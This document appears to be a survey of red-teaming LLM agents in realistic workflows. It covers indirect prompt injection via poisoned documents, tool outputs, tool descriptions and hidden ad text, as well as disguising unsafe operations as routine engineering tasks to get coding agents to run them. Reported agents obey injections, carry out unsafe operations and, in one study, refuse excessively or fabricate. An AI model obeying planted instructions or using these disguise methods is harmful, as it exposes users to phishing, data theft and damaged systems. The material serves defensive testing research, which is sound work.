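# Red-teaming LLM agents inside their working environment

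## What it means to test an agent inside its workflow

An LLM agent is a large language model that carries out a task over several steps by calling tools, such as a search engine or an email client, and acting on the results. Red-teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its faults. To red-team an agent inside its workflow, testers place attacks in the documents, tool results, memory and messages that the agent handles during real or realistic work, and watch what it does. An older kind of test, which sends a model a list of hostile prompts and checks its replies, leaves out most of what an agent encounters.

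*A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a testing framework from NVIDIA and the security company Lakera, using NVIDIA's open-source AI-Q Research Assistant as an example. A user uploads a collection of documents and asks for a report, such as one on cystic fibrosis. The assistant breaks the request into smaller queries, pulls passages from the collection and the web, summarises them, runs further searches to fill the gaps, and formats the result. An attacker could plant an instruction in one of the documents telling the assistant to add a malicious link to the report. If the attack works, the user receives a report with a phishing link among the references, even though they asked for nothing harmful and may never have read that document.

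The workflow is everything around the model as it runs: the prompts that steer it, the search tools, the retrieved passages, and the people who supply documents and read reports. State is whatever persists and changes as the agent works. For AI-Q, it is mainly the document collection and the growing draft. For an agent with an email account, it would also include the mailbox, any saved memory, and the permissions people have granted.

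*Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng et al., 2026) treats an agent as a complete software system whose behaviour comes from the interaction between the model, the surrounding programs and the interfaces to outside services, which is a reason to test them together. For the poisoned document to work, the search has to retrieve the bad passage, the ranking step has to keep it, the first summary has to include the link, and the later revisions have to leave it in. Pasting the same instruction into a chat window tests only whether the model obeys it there.

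AI-Q has little autonomy, since its steps run in a fixed order and no model chooses which tool to use next. In their experiments, Ghosh and colleagues inserted the attack text directly into the search tools' results rather than poisoning a document, so they did not test whether the search would have found a poisoned document.

The planted instruction is an indirect prompt injection. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *AgentDojo* that language models receive instructions and data as one stream of text and have no formal way to tell them apart. Prompt injections exploit this. An injection is direct when the user types it to override the developer's standing instructions, and indirect when it is in third-party content that the agent retrieves. Work on agents often uses "direct" more broadly. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, apply it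 to any case in which the user is the attacker and asks the agent to do harm, sometimes with the help of planted content.

Direct and indirect attacks usually have different victims, so testers choose different scenarios for each. Ghosh and colleagues saw no reason for users to steal their own data, so their direct tests of AI-Q mostly used unsafe research requests. They reserved disguised links and attempts to bias a report for the indirect tests.

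### From fixed prompts to production

In the least realistic tests, only the model is real. The tester gives the model a fixed prompt, sometimes with a canned tool result included, and records the reply. The InjecAgent test set, for example, presents one hostile piece of text as though a tool had returned it, and does not examine how the model would have planned the task. The indirect-injection test in Microsoft's *AI Red Teaming Agent*, an automated testing service, similarly pairs harmless user requests with mock tool outputs that contain slots for attack text.

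At the next level up, a second language model simulates the tools. The agent chooses its own calls, and the model writes a response to fit each one, without a working service behind it. This method is several years old and still in use. *X-AgentRed* (Jung, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a project at Meta, used Claude Opus 4.8 to imitate 30 services with 914 tools and update each service's state as the agent worked.

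Simulating services with a language model takes less work than building working copies of them. Chen and colleagues, who built copies, put more than 16,000 expert hours over 20 months into their platform and its test set. But a simulating model might accept a call that the real service would reject, or lose track of an earlier change. *EnvSimBench* (2026) tests whether a language model can reliably replace executable tools, and criticizes earlier simulation work for never defining fidelity as something to measure. A further complication in the Meta experiments is that Claude Opus 4.8 also devised the attack scenarios and was one of the four models under attack.

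A sandbox with working tools removes the need for a simulator. A sandbox is an isolated environment meant to keep the agent's actions from affecting anything outside it. DTap contains more than 50 such environments, modelled on services like Gmail, Slack and PayPal, each with its own interface, server software and database. When the agent sends a payment, code runs and a record changes, though the company, customers and money are fictional. Microsoft recommends that developers use a similar "purple environment", a non-production setting configured with production-like resources.

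*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 40 benchmarks that appeared between April 2023 and March 2026. It classes 34 as sandboxed, four as running real tools in software containers, one as live and one as emulated by a language model. The "sandboxed" class is broad enough to include InjecAgent, which uses canned results, and a benchmark whose 104 tools are synthetic, so the figure of 34 is a poor guide to how many benchmarks have tools that really do anything.

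In a live laboratory, the accounts and the people are real too. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents working email accounts, a private chat server and persistent memory on isolated machines, and had twenty researchers interact with them for two weeks. The social situation was still artificial, because the researchers were there to probe the agents.

A test in production uses the deployed system that serves real users, so everything is real except the attacker's intentions. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework that generates test scenarios automatically, proposes moving towards real use in stages. Testers would first add uncertainty and tool failures to the simulator, then move selected scenarios to staging copies of real applications with the actual programming interfaces, and only then test in limited, monitored workflows where a human approves any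 consequential action. This is still a plan, and the field as a whole has not got much further. Across the 355 papers that Ge and colleagues reviewed, controlled evaluations are common and evidence from sustained operation is more limited.

### Three meanings of "live"

Testers call a test live for at least three different reasons. One is that the agent encounters the hostile text in something it reads as part of its job, such as an inbox or a search result. Another is that state persists, so a file the agent deleted early on is still missing later, and a false note in its memory is still there the next day. A third is that the test can harm real users or systems, as when an email reaches a stranger.

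| Setting | Attacks arrive through working channels | State persists | Real users or systems can be affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts and canned results | No | No | No |
| Tools played by a model | No, a model writes each result | As far as the simulating model keeps track | No |
| Sandbox with working tools | Yes, in copies of services | Usually until the task ends | No, as long as the isolation holds |
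| Live laboratory | Yes | For days or weeks | Yes, if the accounts can reach outsiders |
| Production | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A test can therefore be live in the first two senses but not in the third. In the AI-Q experiments, for example, the attack text travelled through the assistant's own pipeline, with 43 papers and clinical studies on cystic fibrosis loaded for the medical scenario, and each stage worked on the previous stage's output. Ghosh and colleagues call an attacker in this position "in-band", meaning that the attack comes through the channels of ordinary work. They want this phase of testing confined to an air-gapped sandbox, which has no connection to outside networks, so an in-band test need not touch production.

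Persistence deserves more attention than it tends to get, because some failures only emerge over several actions. Jung and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to email the week's report to the client contact named in a shared document. The agent makes five calls across several services. The rules allow each call, but together the calls send an internal report outside the company. A canned tool result would not reveal this failure, because no single result contains the fault.

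### ToolEmu, AgentDojo and what followed

Testing inside the workflow departs from two earlier tests, which later researchers have both used and criticised. One of them, ToolEmu (2023), introduced tools simulated by a language model. GPT-4 acted out 311 tools in 144 test cases, and a language model also scored the outcome. The simulated tools included banking, medical records, smart locks and traffic control. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025), which used ToolEmu, explains that the user instructions were harmless but incomplete. ToolEmu therefore mainly tested whether an agent would do damage by guessing at what the user had left out. Li, Fung and colleagues report that a case took about 15 minutes, compared with roughly eight hours in a real sandbox. Human reviewers confirmed that 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu flagged were real-world risks.

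The design has a deeper problem when used to test prompt injection. Debenedetti and colleagues noted that an instruction meant to hijack the agent might also hijack the model that simulates the tools or the model that scores the results, so stronger attacks could make the measurement less reliable.

AgentDojo, published in June 2024, uses ordinary code instead of a language model both to run the tools and to judge the outcome. It has four settings: an office workspace, a team chat, a travel agency and a bank. In each, the state is a set of data objects (an inbox, a calendar, a cloud drive) filled with dummy content, and the tools are small programs that read and change those objects. AgentDojo pairs every ordinary task for the agent with every attacker goal in the same setting. The office workspace has 40 tasks and 6 goals, which makes 240 pairs, and the four settings together have 97 tasks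 and 629 test cases. After each run, code checks the state to see, for instance, whether the agent sent the attacker's email. The models tested, which developers have long since replaced, solved fewer than 66% of the tasks with no attack present, and the attacks succeeded against the best agents in fewer than 25% of cases.

A fair description of AgentDojo is "stateful but synthetic", though later authors disagree about how realistic it was. Li, Fung and their co-authors list it among the benchmarks that run real tools in containers, which its own description does not support. Chen and colleagues understate its realism, calling its tools static and its outputs hardcoded, with malicious instructions appended at the end. But the tools do change the state, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes the injections as part of realistic content, in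 places such as email bodies where untrusted text would naturally appear.

The more telling criticism is that the tasks rarely require the agent to revise its plan. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, found that only 6 of the 97 do. For example, an agent told to pay the bill in a certain file can plan from the start to read the file and then send money. On such tasks, a defence can stop injections by blocking any action outside the agent's first plan, with almost no loss in task performance. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) makes a similar criticism of the five injection benchmarks it compares. Their tasks are mostly static, and their attacks are templates that aren't tailored to the task.

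AgentDyn was one response. Its 60 tasks average about seven steps, twice as many as AgentDojo's. Each requires replanning and includes a third-party instruction that the agent should follow, such as a request to log in before checkout. Defences that had stopped nearly all attacks on AgentDojo with little effect on legitimate work either let attacks through on AgentDyn or blocked so much legitimate work that the agent was of little use. DTap, which followed in May 2026, focused on the environment. It has fuller copies of real services, and attacks can enter through tools and add-on skills as well as through content.

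AgentDojo is still in use. *SecPO*, an October 2026 paper on training models to resist injection, reports results on both AgentDojo and DTap. It tests each candidate injection on AgentDojo in a fresh environment and gives every DTap task its own environment. This separation makes the results easy to reproduce, and it also prevents anything an attack leaves behind from influencing the agent's next task.

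## Placing attacks at chosen points in a running workflow

AgentDojo's testers plant injections in content that the agent's tools return, such as an email or a file, and then run the agent to the end. Testers who control the whole system can instead insert hostile text between any two steps of the workflow and look for its effects at any later step. Ghosh and colleagues proposed a way to do this in November 2025, as part of a larger framework for testing and defending agents.

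### An attacker, a defender, an evaluator and an overseer

The framework adds four AI agents to the system under test. Three of them, an attacker, a defender and an evaluator, work at individual steps. The attacker plants instructions in retrieved documents, corrupts the arguments of tool calls or replays earlier outputs. The defender protects the same points, for example by limiting what a tool may do, checking the format of each call and quarantining suspicious text. The evaluator reads the traces, which are step-by-step records of a run, and computes measures such as how often the tested agent chose the wrong tool.

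The fourth agent oversees the whole workflow. It holds the organisation's rules on handling data, using tools and calling in a human. Before release it would also red-team the complete system, running attacks from start to finish and across the boundaries between agents.

The attacker, defender and evaluator can all see the inputs, outputs and parameters of the step where they work, and the intermediate state of the workflow. They can read selected parts of the global state but cannot change it. The overseer can see everything, including the internal state of the other three.

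Ghosh and colleagues expect an in-band attacker to expose faults that appear only when the system runs under realistic conditions and carries state from step to step. They list tasks that go to the wrong component, data formats that break easily, unsafe chains of tool calls, and too much reliance on supposedly trusted data. Their case study could test little of this because AI-Q, with its fixed order of steps and read-only tools, has few chances to misroute a task or chain tools dangerously. They acknowledge that their scenarios leave out tool misuse. The case study is mainly evidence about misplaced trust in data.

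The attacker and evaluator run during a discovery phase, which should take place in an air-gapped sandbox. Developers then remove the attacker, add defences where the tests found weaknesses, and move the system into production. The defender and evaluator can remain to protect and monitor it. After release, developers can repeat the discovery phase periodically, since a new model or tool may introduce new faults.

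Ghosh and colleagues left the overseer for future work. This is a sizeable gap, because the overseer is meant to define, store and run the test scenarios. In the case study, people designed the scenarios and chose the test points by hand.

### Agent Red Teaming via Probes

The testing method, Agent Red Teaming via Probes, starts by treating the workflow as a graph. The nodes are the parts that process information, such as models, tools, retrieval systems, memory and people, and the edges are the messages between them.

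If a tester plants the poisoned document that tells AI-Q to add a malicious link to its report, and no link appears, the tester doesn't know whether the summarising model resisted the instruction or never received it. Writing a document that the search reliably finds is also slow, and a change to the search settings can undo that work.

Agent Red Teaming via Probes skips that part. A piece of software called an injection probe intercepts the search results before they reach the summarising model and adds the attack text, as though the search had found it. Ghosh and colleagues compare this to unit testing, in which programmers test one component at a time, except that here the component stays inside the complete running application. Evaluation probes then measure the effect at one or more later nodes. With several, a tester can see whether an attack stops at the first summary or reaches the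 final report.

Each test scenario is a threat snapshot. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025), from a project by Lakera and the UK AI Security Institute, had introduced the idea a month earlier. Each of its snapshots preserved a single call to a model and contained the full text the model would receive, a rule for inserting an attack and a rule for scoring the output. A language model keeps nothing between calls, so anything the agent has learned so far must be in the text the model receives, and a saved copy of that text recreates the situation. This allowed Bazinska and colleagues to compare 34 models without building a working agent.

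Ghosh and colleagues replaced the saved text with a location in a running system, so the material around the attack is whatever the workflow produced on that run. Their snapshots have five fields:

| Field | What it specifies | Example from AI-Q |
|---|---|---|
| Injection probe | The single point where the attack enters | Results from the search tools |
| Evaluation probes | The points where testers measure the effect | First summary, revision and final report |
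| Attack objective | What the attacker wants | Links in the report that carry the user's details |
| Metric | How to turn an output into a score from 0 to 1 | A language model acting as judge |
| Expected output | What the metric should look for | Full score for links with the details filled in, half for links without them |

A snapshot contains no attack text. Adding an attack text turns it into what the paper calls a "threat executable", which has everything needed for a run. Keeping snapshots and attack texts separate lets testers try many texts against one scenario, or repeat the same tests after changing the model. For AI-Q, the researchers wrote 22 snapshots, paired each with 21 attack texts and ran every pair five times because a model's output varies. That made 2,310 runs, with three measurements in each.

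The injection probes were at the two points where an outsider could realistically supply content. One was the user's input, for cases where the user is the attacker. The other was the output of the search tools, which covers both the uploaded documents and the web. The evaluation probes were at the three stages where AI-Q writes or revises text. AI-Q always goes through the same stages, so every run gave a reading at all three. An agent that chose its own steps might skip some of them, which would make its runs harder to compare.

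Choosing these points takes expertise, and Ghosh and colleagues hoped that software would eventually propose them from an agent's source code. MUZZLE, a tool originally built for web agents, now does part of this by searching records of an agent's past runs for promising injection points. *Conartist* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, tests its own attack method against MUZZLE.

### The difference between a 2% risk and a 40% risk

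Injecting after the search makes tests quicker and easier to interpret, but it changes what they measure. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that an attacker plants a document in AI-Q's collection and that the search retrieves it in 10% of runs. The ranking step keeps it in half of those cases, and when the summarising model does see it, the model obeys 40% of the time. Out of 1,000 runs, the search retrieves the document in 100, the ranking step passes it on in 50, and the attack succeeds in 20. The end-to-end risk is

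0.10 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.02, or 2%.

A probe that inserts the same text after retrieval and ranking would measure 40%.

Both figures are correct. A user gets a bad report in 2% of the cases where someone plants this document, and a company needs this figure to decide how much to worry about planted documents. Once hostile text reaches the model, the model obeys it 40% of the time, which is the figure an engineer needs when choosing between two summarising models.

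The engineer would also struggle to use the end-to-end figure to compare models. If a new model obeys only 20% of the time, the expected number of successful attacks in 200 end-to-end runs falls from four to two, a difference that could easily be chance. In 200 runs with a probe, it falls from 80 to 40.

Bazinska and colleagues say that a snapshot cannot show how likely a retrieval system is to return a poisoned document. Reporting the 40% as the chance that a planted document does harm would overstate the risk twentyfold.

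The 2% figure can also mislead, because the retrieval rate depends on the attacker's effort. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary malicious text was never retrieved for natural queries in 11 standard document collections, but that a determined attacker could make retrieval almost certain. If retrieval in the invented example rose to 100% and nothing else changed, the end-to-end risk would rise from 2% to 20%, while the probe would still measure 40%.

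Measuring only the first step, whether an injection reaches the model, does not show how many attacks would succeed. In *SearchInject*, Zhou, Jing and colleagues (2026) tested a filter designed to keep pages with injections out of the model's context. They could measure how often it removed such pages, but not estimate how many attacks it would prevent, because in a follow-up with 104 cases they confirmed no successful attacks even without the filter.

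### When the stages affect one another

The multiplication above is valid only if each percentage describes the cases that got through the previous stage. A probe doesn't measure this, because it inserts the text on every run, including runs where the search would never have found it. The model might respond differently in runs where the search does find the text.

In *Can It Reach the Generator?*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested seven published attacks that edit a product's description so that a shopping assistant will recommend it. In one condition, they placed the edited description directly in the assistant's context, as earlier studies had done. In the other, they put it back into the product collection and ran the full workflow, in which a search picked ten products, a language model reranked them and passed on the top five, and the assistant recommended three.

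When the attacked product had originally ranked tenth, about a fifth of the edited descriptions failed to make the search's top ten. This happened most often with a simple attack that appends a fixed instruction to the description. The attack had been the best at moving a product up the ranking when the search was bypassed, but only 59.3% of its descriptions made the top ten when the search was included, because the added text made them a poorer match for the query.

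The reranker had the opposite effect. Because it was also a language model, the attacks could influence it, and it often moved the attacked product up the list. Adding it to a test with a fixed set of products raised the attacks' success rate by an average of 16.5 percentage points, though cutting the list to five products then reversed part of that gain. A probe that skips the reranker can therefore underestimate an attack as well as overestimate it. The size of the effect may be specific to this experiment, because one small model, Qwen3-8B, did both the reranking and the recommending. Yin and colleagues chose it partly because it was known to be highly vulnerable.

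Chang and colleagues found that ordinary malicious text was never retrieved, whereas most of the text in Yin and colleagues' experiment was. The two results are compatible because Chang and colleagues added a new malicious item to a large collection, while Yin and colleagues edited products that already ranked sixth or tenth. An attacker who can alter a page that people already find can get malicious text retrieved much more easily.

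*Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes such differences explicit by sorting attackers by what they control. Some can only publish their own pages. Others can edit popular pages that belong to someone else, for instance by adding a comment. More powerful attackers can insert entries directly into search results, through an advertising slot or a compromised search service. This last group doesn't need to get a page retrieved, so a probe at the search results imitates what they would do, and the 40% in the example would be close to the end-to-end risk. Luo and colleagues argue that researchers should always report the attacker's capabilities and knowledge alongside a success rate, since the rates are not comparable otherwise.

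Research assistants may search dozens or hundreds of times for one report, so the retrieval rate per search differs from the rate per report. According to Luo and colleagues, having many sources dilutes the effect of a single poisoned document, but a document that influences the assistant's plan can also steer its later searches.

### The same text in a different place

Even when a probe delivers the attack directly to the model, the choice of entry point can change which model looks safer. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, tested 13 models on AgentDojo's tasks. They gave each agent an extra, attacker-controlled tool and varied only whether the attack text appeared in the tool's output or in its description, which the model reads before choosing a tool.

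In 35 of the 78 possible pairs of models (44.9%), one model was safer against attacks placed in the tool's output and the other was safer against attacks placed in its description. Attacks on Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 8.8% of the time through the output and 74.6% through the description. For GPT-4.1, the rates were 54.9% and 6.8%.

For most models, testing only the tool's output came close to revealing the worse result. The median underestimate was 1.4 percentage points, and two models accounted for much of the higher average of 9.1. Results from three of AgentDojo's settings correctly predicted the weaker position in the fourth 76.9% of the time, but a tester still has to try both positions in at least some settings. The AI-Q study put no probes in tool descriptions, so it did not test that route.

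### DoomArena

DoomArena, a framework released in April 2025, places attacks from outside the agent. Boisvert, Bansal and colleagues (2025) built it at ServiceNow Research with collaborators at the University of Washington. It adds attacks to test environments that developers already use and has no tasks of its own, whereas AgentDojo supports only tasks written for its own environment.

A tester starts with an existing task that has a check for whether the agent completed it. The tester writes a short configuration with three entries: the hostile component, the attack to use, and a "success filter" that checks whether the attack worked, for example by looking for an unauthorised refund. Software called an attack gateway wraps around the environment and adds the hostile content before the agent sees it. Each environment needs its own gateway, but the attacks are separate from the gateway,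 so testers can reuse them in other environments.

The configuration corresponds roughly to a threat snapshot. DoomArena specifies which party is hostile, such as the user, a product database or a web page, and checks the outcome, while Agent Red Teaming via Probes specifies a point inside the workflow and follows the attack through the later steps. DoomArena also measures how well the agent does its ordinary work with and without attacks, which Ghosh and colleagues did not do for AI-Q. Neither method estimates how often an attacker would get hostile text in front of the agent.

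Boisvert and colleagues tested DoomArena in two environments. The first, τ-bench, simulates customer service for an airline and a retailer. In one threat model, a hostile user presses the agent for compensation or upgrades it shouldn't give. In another, the attacker uses the product catalogue to try to extract the customer's name and postcode. The second, BrowserGym, tests web agents, here on copies of Reddit and an online shop. The user is honest, and the attacker buys a banner or pop-up advertisement containing text that is hidden from people but visible to the agent. Boisvert and colleagues also sketched a gateway for OSWorld, which tests agents that operate a desktop computer, but reported no results from it.

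To show how much the threat model matters, they point out that changing a few lines of configuration, from a hostile user to a hostile catalogue, raised the attack success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2.7% to 39.1%. But their full results show that the 2.7% comes from the airline and the 39.1% from the retailer, where the agent was also set up differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the threat model.

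The tests of combined attacks are more informative, though the models are now old. These are the success rates on the two websites, with no defence:

| Website | Model | Banner only | Pop-up only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit copy | GPT-4o | 80.7% | 97.4% | 98.2% |
| Reddit copy | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.5% | 88.5% | 96.4% |
| Online shop | GPT-4o | 35.4% | 92.7% | 92.2% |
| Online shop | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.6% | 42.7% | 97.4% |

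In the first three rows, the pop-up was already so effective that the banner could add little. In the last row, at least one of the two attacks would have succeeded about 66% of the time if they had worked independently, but the actual figure was 97.4%. A tester who tried them only one at a time would have thought Claude fairly resistant to pop-ups in the shop.

The results from the retailer are harder to interpret. Adding a hostile user to the hostile catalogue raised the success rate against GPT-4o from 34.8% to 70.8%, but barely changed the rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which went from 39.1% to 39.5%. Some of GPT-4o's increase may come from the selection of trials, because the combined figures include only trials in which both attacks had a chance to run, while the catalogue figures include all trials. Boisvert and colleagues also broke down GPT-4o's combined results by type of task.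 In most categories, the hostile user's attempt to get an unauthorised refund rarely succeeded on its own, and they concluded that it relied on the catalogue attack to steal personal details. Both attacks succeeded together more often when the task was to cancel an order, and both failed more often when it was to return a product.

Later researchers have mostly used DoomArena to test defences. *FocusAgent* (2025), which presents a method for trimming long web pages before an agent reads them, reuses the banner and pop-up attacks. It adds a variant that replaces the user's goal with a similar one instead of sending the agent to another website. The variant worked only as a banner, because the pop-up disappeared once the agent closed it and had little influence on later steps.

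*CausalArmor* (2026) uses the τ-bench part of DoomArena to test a defence against injections. The attacker reads the whole conversation between the user and the agent and adapts its text to it. Without a defence, attacks on Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 89.47% of the time. The attacker could also delete from the database information that the agent needed, which often made the user's task impossible however well the defence worked. Task success under attack was therefore close to zero for every method, and the researchers had to judge the defences' effect on ordinary work from runs without attacks.

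DoomArena's gateways give testers a common way to attack several environments, but no equivalent exists yet for research assistants. In November 2026, Luo and colleagues called for a shared interface for injecting attacks into these assistants, along with frozen copies of the web and swappable ranking components. The SafeSearch benchmark offers a compromise by adding a single controlled website to real search results. This keeps the surrounding material realistic without putting anything hostile on the public web, but it does not show how often a real attacker's page would have appeared in those results.

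## Fitting an attack to the agent's task and surroundings

Hostile text has to suit the agent's task and surroundings, even when a probe delivers it to the right step of a workflow. AI-Q has no email account, so an instruction to forward the user's messages would always fail. A tester who counted those failures as resistance would learn nothing about the links an attacker could get AI-Q to put in its reports.

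Ghosh and colleagues therefore require each attack to match the application, the point of entry, the attacker's goal and the way the test scores success. Matching the scoring can make an attack less realistic. For example, the AI-Q attack that puts the user's details into links asks for only two of them. Known attacks of this kind try to extract much more, but the researchers chose a simpler version that a judge could score more easily.

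### Why stock attacks mislead

Developers often test chatbots with published collections of attack prompts. Ghosh and colleagues give several reasons why this works badly on agents. Some methods send a very large number of variations until one works, and each attempt takes far more time and computing power on an agent than on a chatbot. Published attacks also lack context, since nobody wrote them for the application under test. Many work only on particular models, and a change of model, settings or guardrails can make even a good attack useless.

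Stock collections of attacks are still useful as a basic check that a system resists well-known tricks. Ghosh and colleagues regard a good score on one as an upper limit on the system's security, since better attacks can only lower the estimate.

For AI-Q, experienced red-teamers first wrote strong attacks for each threat snapshot. These attacks showed that the goal was achievable and that the test could measure it. Lakera's attacker agent then produced variants. It could use a language model trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) to attack agents, a library of proven methods, and a program that rewrites existing attacks. Each scenario received 20 fitted attacks and one baseline attack.

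At least one attack succeeded in 19 of the 22 scenarios, including some with very low average scores. Because the averages pool all 21 attacks, they do not show how much fitting an attack to the agent's task and surroundings contributed.

### Unsafe operations inside programming tasks

*Execution-Grounded Security Testing for Coding Agents in Software Engineering Pipelines* (Ge, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of context more directly, using agents that write and run code. Its goals came from RedCode-Exec, an existing test set of 25 risky scenarios with 30 unsafe operations each. For example, an agent might add a command to a startup file, where it would keep running in later sessions. The test has a "code" version, which gives the agent risky code to run, and a "text" version, which gives it a description and leaves it to work out the commands.

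The test starts with a plain request for the unsafe operation. If the agent refuses, a second language model, GPT-4.1, disguises the operation as one step in a routine engineering task: a unit test, a regression test, a crash reproduction, or a check of the software environment. Software checks the sandbox's files and logs for the operation's effect.

If the agent refuses, the attacking model mainly revises the stated purpose of the task. If the agent agrees but the operation does not happen, the attacking model revises the practical instructions. The researchers allowed two rounds of revision with up to four variants in each. Each attempt reaches the agent as a user's request, so the study tests direct attacks and provides little evidence about text planted in a document.

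The table shows how often the unsafe operation took place for six of the 14 combinations of agent and model:

| Agent and model | Code, plain request | Code, full method | Text, plain request | Text, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, GPT-4o | 60.4% | 93.7% | 37.9% | 89.6% |
| ReAct, GPT-5.1 | 83.9% | 84.1% | 11.8% | 40.3% |
| CodeAct, GPT-4.1 | 13.6% | 80.4% | 3.2% | 43.4% |
| OpenCodeInterpreter, CodeLlama 7B | 5.7% | 62.4% | 22.6% | 26.7% |
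| Codex CLI, GPT-5.1 | 79.7% | 96.7% | 80.4% | 100.0% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 69.8% | 92.5% | 61.4% | 86.9% |

The paper's headline comparison mislabels two success rates as refusal rates. Its detailed results show that 44.36% on code and 28.02% on text are the average success rates of plain requests across the 12 open-source combinations. The average refusal rates were about 34% and 52%. The full method raised success to 73.61% on code and 53.93% on text, which is still a large gain of 25 to 30 percentage points.

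Many of the operations needed no disguise, and Codex CLI carried out about 80% of the plain requests. Ge, Sun and colleagues acknowledge that agents may be less likely to refuse operations with limited effects, and their scenarios include some as mild as a tax calculation. Codex CLI's refusals on code fell from 98 to 13, out of 570 operations, so the final success rate of 97% on code does not mean that the disguise overcame 97% of refusals.

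An attack's success rate can also be low because the agents lack ability. On the text version, the agents often accepted the disguised task but failed to carry out the operation. A more capable model that was equally willing would have done more damage.

To see which parts of the method mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time, using ReAct with GPT-4o on the code version. Plain requests succeeded 60.4% of the time. Putting the operation inside an engineering task, without revising it afterwards, cut refusals from 38.3% to 7.6% but raised success only to 61.1%. Revising after refusals raised success to 90.0%, revising after failed executions to 85.2%, and doing both to 93.7%. Regression tests alone reached 73.3%, while each of the other three kinds of engineering task reached at least 87%.

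Some of the gain from feedback may come from extra attempts, since the version without revisions seems to have had only one attempt per goal. A comparison with three older jailbreak methods is fairer, because they had the same total budget as the full method. The older methods also often reduced refusals, but their effect on success was small or unstable, and negative in several domains. Ge, Sun and colleagues think the tricks these methods use to get past a refusal also garble the instructions, leaving it unclear what the agent should run.

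Feedback on an attack can be more detailed than "refused" or "failed". In *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems*, Zhu and Yang (2026) score each injection by how far it moves the agent through a series of harmful tool calls, and train an attacking model on those scores. An injection that gets the agent through most of the series scores higher than one the agent ignores, even if both fail. In AgentDojo's team-chat setting, their attacks succeeded 77.1% of the time, against 58.3% for the best earlier automated method. The tester has to know the series in advance, which Zhu and Yang consider reasonable because anyone who sets a goal should know what actions it requires.

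### How CART divides its test budget

Feedback can also guide the choice of what to test next. Microsoft researchers Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) built a system for this called *CART* (Closed-Loop Adaptive Red Teaming). One language model writes each test, another is the target and a third judges the result. The target can be a plain chatbot or an agent with tools.

CART first tests each of its 12 risk categories. It reserves about a quarter of all tests for cases adapted from existing benchmarks. After the first pass, each remaining test has a 55% chance of being a deliberate attempt to exploit a weakness, and otherwise uses a randomly chosen strategy. In both cases, CART picks the category by Thompson sampling. For each category, it draws a random guess at the failure rate from a probability distribution based on the results so far, then tests the category with the highest guess. Categories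 with few tests have wide distributions, so CART still tests them occasionally, while it often tests categories that keep producing failures.

For a category with *n* tests and *f* failures, CART draws the guess from the distribution Beta(*f* + 1, *n* − *f* + 1), whose average is (*f* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If one category has failed 8 tests out of 10, a second has passed its only test, and a third has passed all 20, the average guesses are 75%, 33% and about 5%. CART would mostly choose the first, sometimes the second and almost never the third.

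In a 99-round example, the first 12 tests found nothing. The thirteenth found a failure in which the model treated an earlier falsehood as true and built on it. Of the 87 tests after the first pass, 58 went to the two weakest categories. To keep tests from repeating one another, CART shows the test writer short descriptions of recent and high-scoring tests and requires it to vary features such as the setting, the language or the user's role.

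Zhang and colleagues compared CART with sending the original benchmark prompts unchanged. CART caused a higher failure rate on every target where they compared the two. The difference was largest for agents, which almost never failed on the unchanged prompts.

The gain depended heavily on which model wrote the tests. With Kimi K2.6 as the target and Gemini as the judge, unchanged prompts produced failures 4.1% of the time. CART raised that rate to 9.7% when Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the tests and to 77.0% when GPT-5.5 did. Across 49 pairings of seven test writers and seven judges, the choice of test writer accounted for 73.9% of the variation and the choice of judge for 5.6%. A developer who ran CART with a weak test writer could easily think a model is much safer than it is.

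These gains are hard to interpret for other reasons too. CART concentrates its testing where it has already found failures, which accounts for part of the higher failure rate. It also counts problems that the original prompts were not designed to find. On a group of benchmarks about harmful requests, many of its failures were excessive refusals, fabrications or misplaced confidence. The study doesn't include a comparison with randomly rewritten prompts, so it is unclear how much the feedback added beyond the rewriting. Zhang and colleagues suggest that comparison for future work. They describe their results as failures found by the search and make no claim about how often failures occur in real use.

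CART adapts its attack from one test to the next, but its agents work with mock tools that return fixed results, so the surroundings hardly react to what the agent does. In this respect, CART is less realistic than AgentDojo.

### Fixed attacks and adaptive ones

The case for adaptive attacks comes mainly from tests of defences. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere re-examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. For each defence, the researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to break it and gave it plenty of computing power. Against most of the defences, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

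Two of the defences rely on prompting. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted content. On AgentDojo's fixed attacks, attack success rates were as low as 1%, but an automated search that kept rewriting the injection raised them above 95% for both defences. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Of the four filters that scan for injections, three let through more than 90% of the adapted attacks, and the fourth, PIGuard, let through 71%.

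Human attackers did even better than the automated search. More than 500 people took part in an online competition, with limited information about the systems they were attacking. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, together they broke every one, while the automated search broke 69%.

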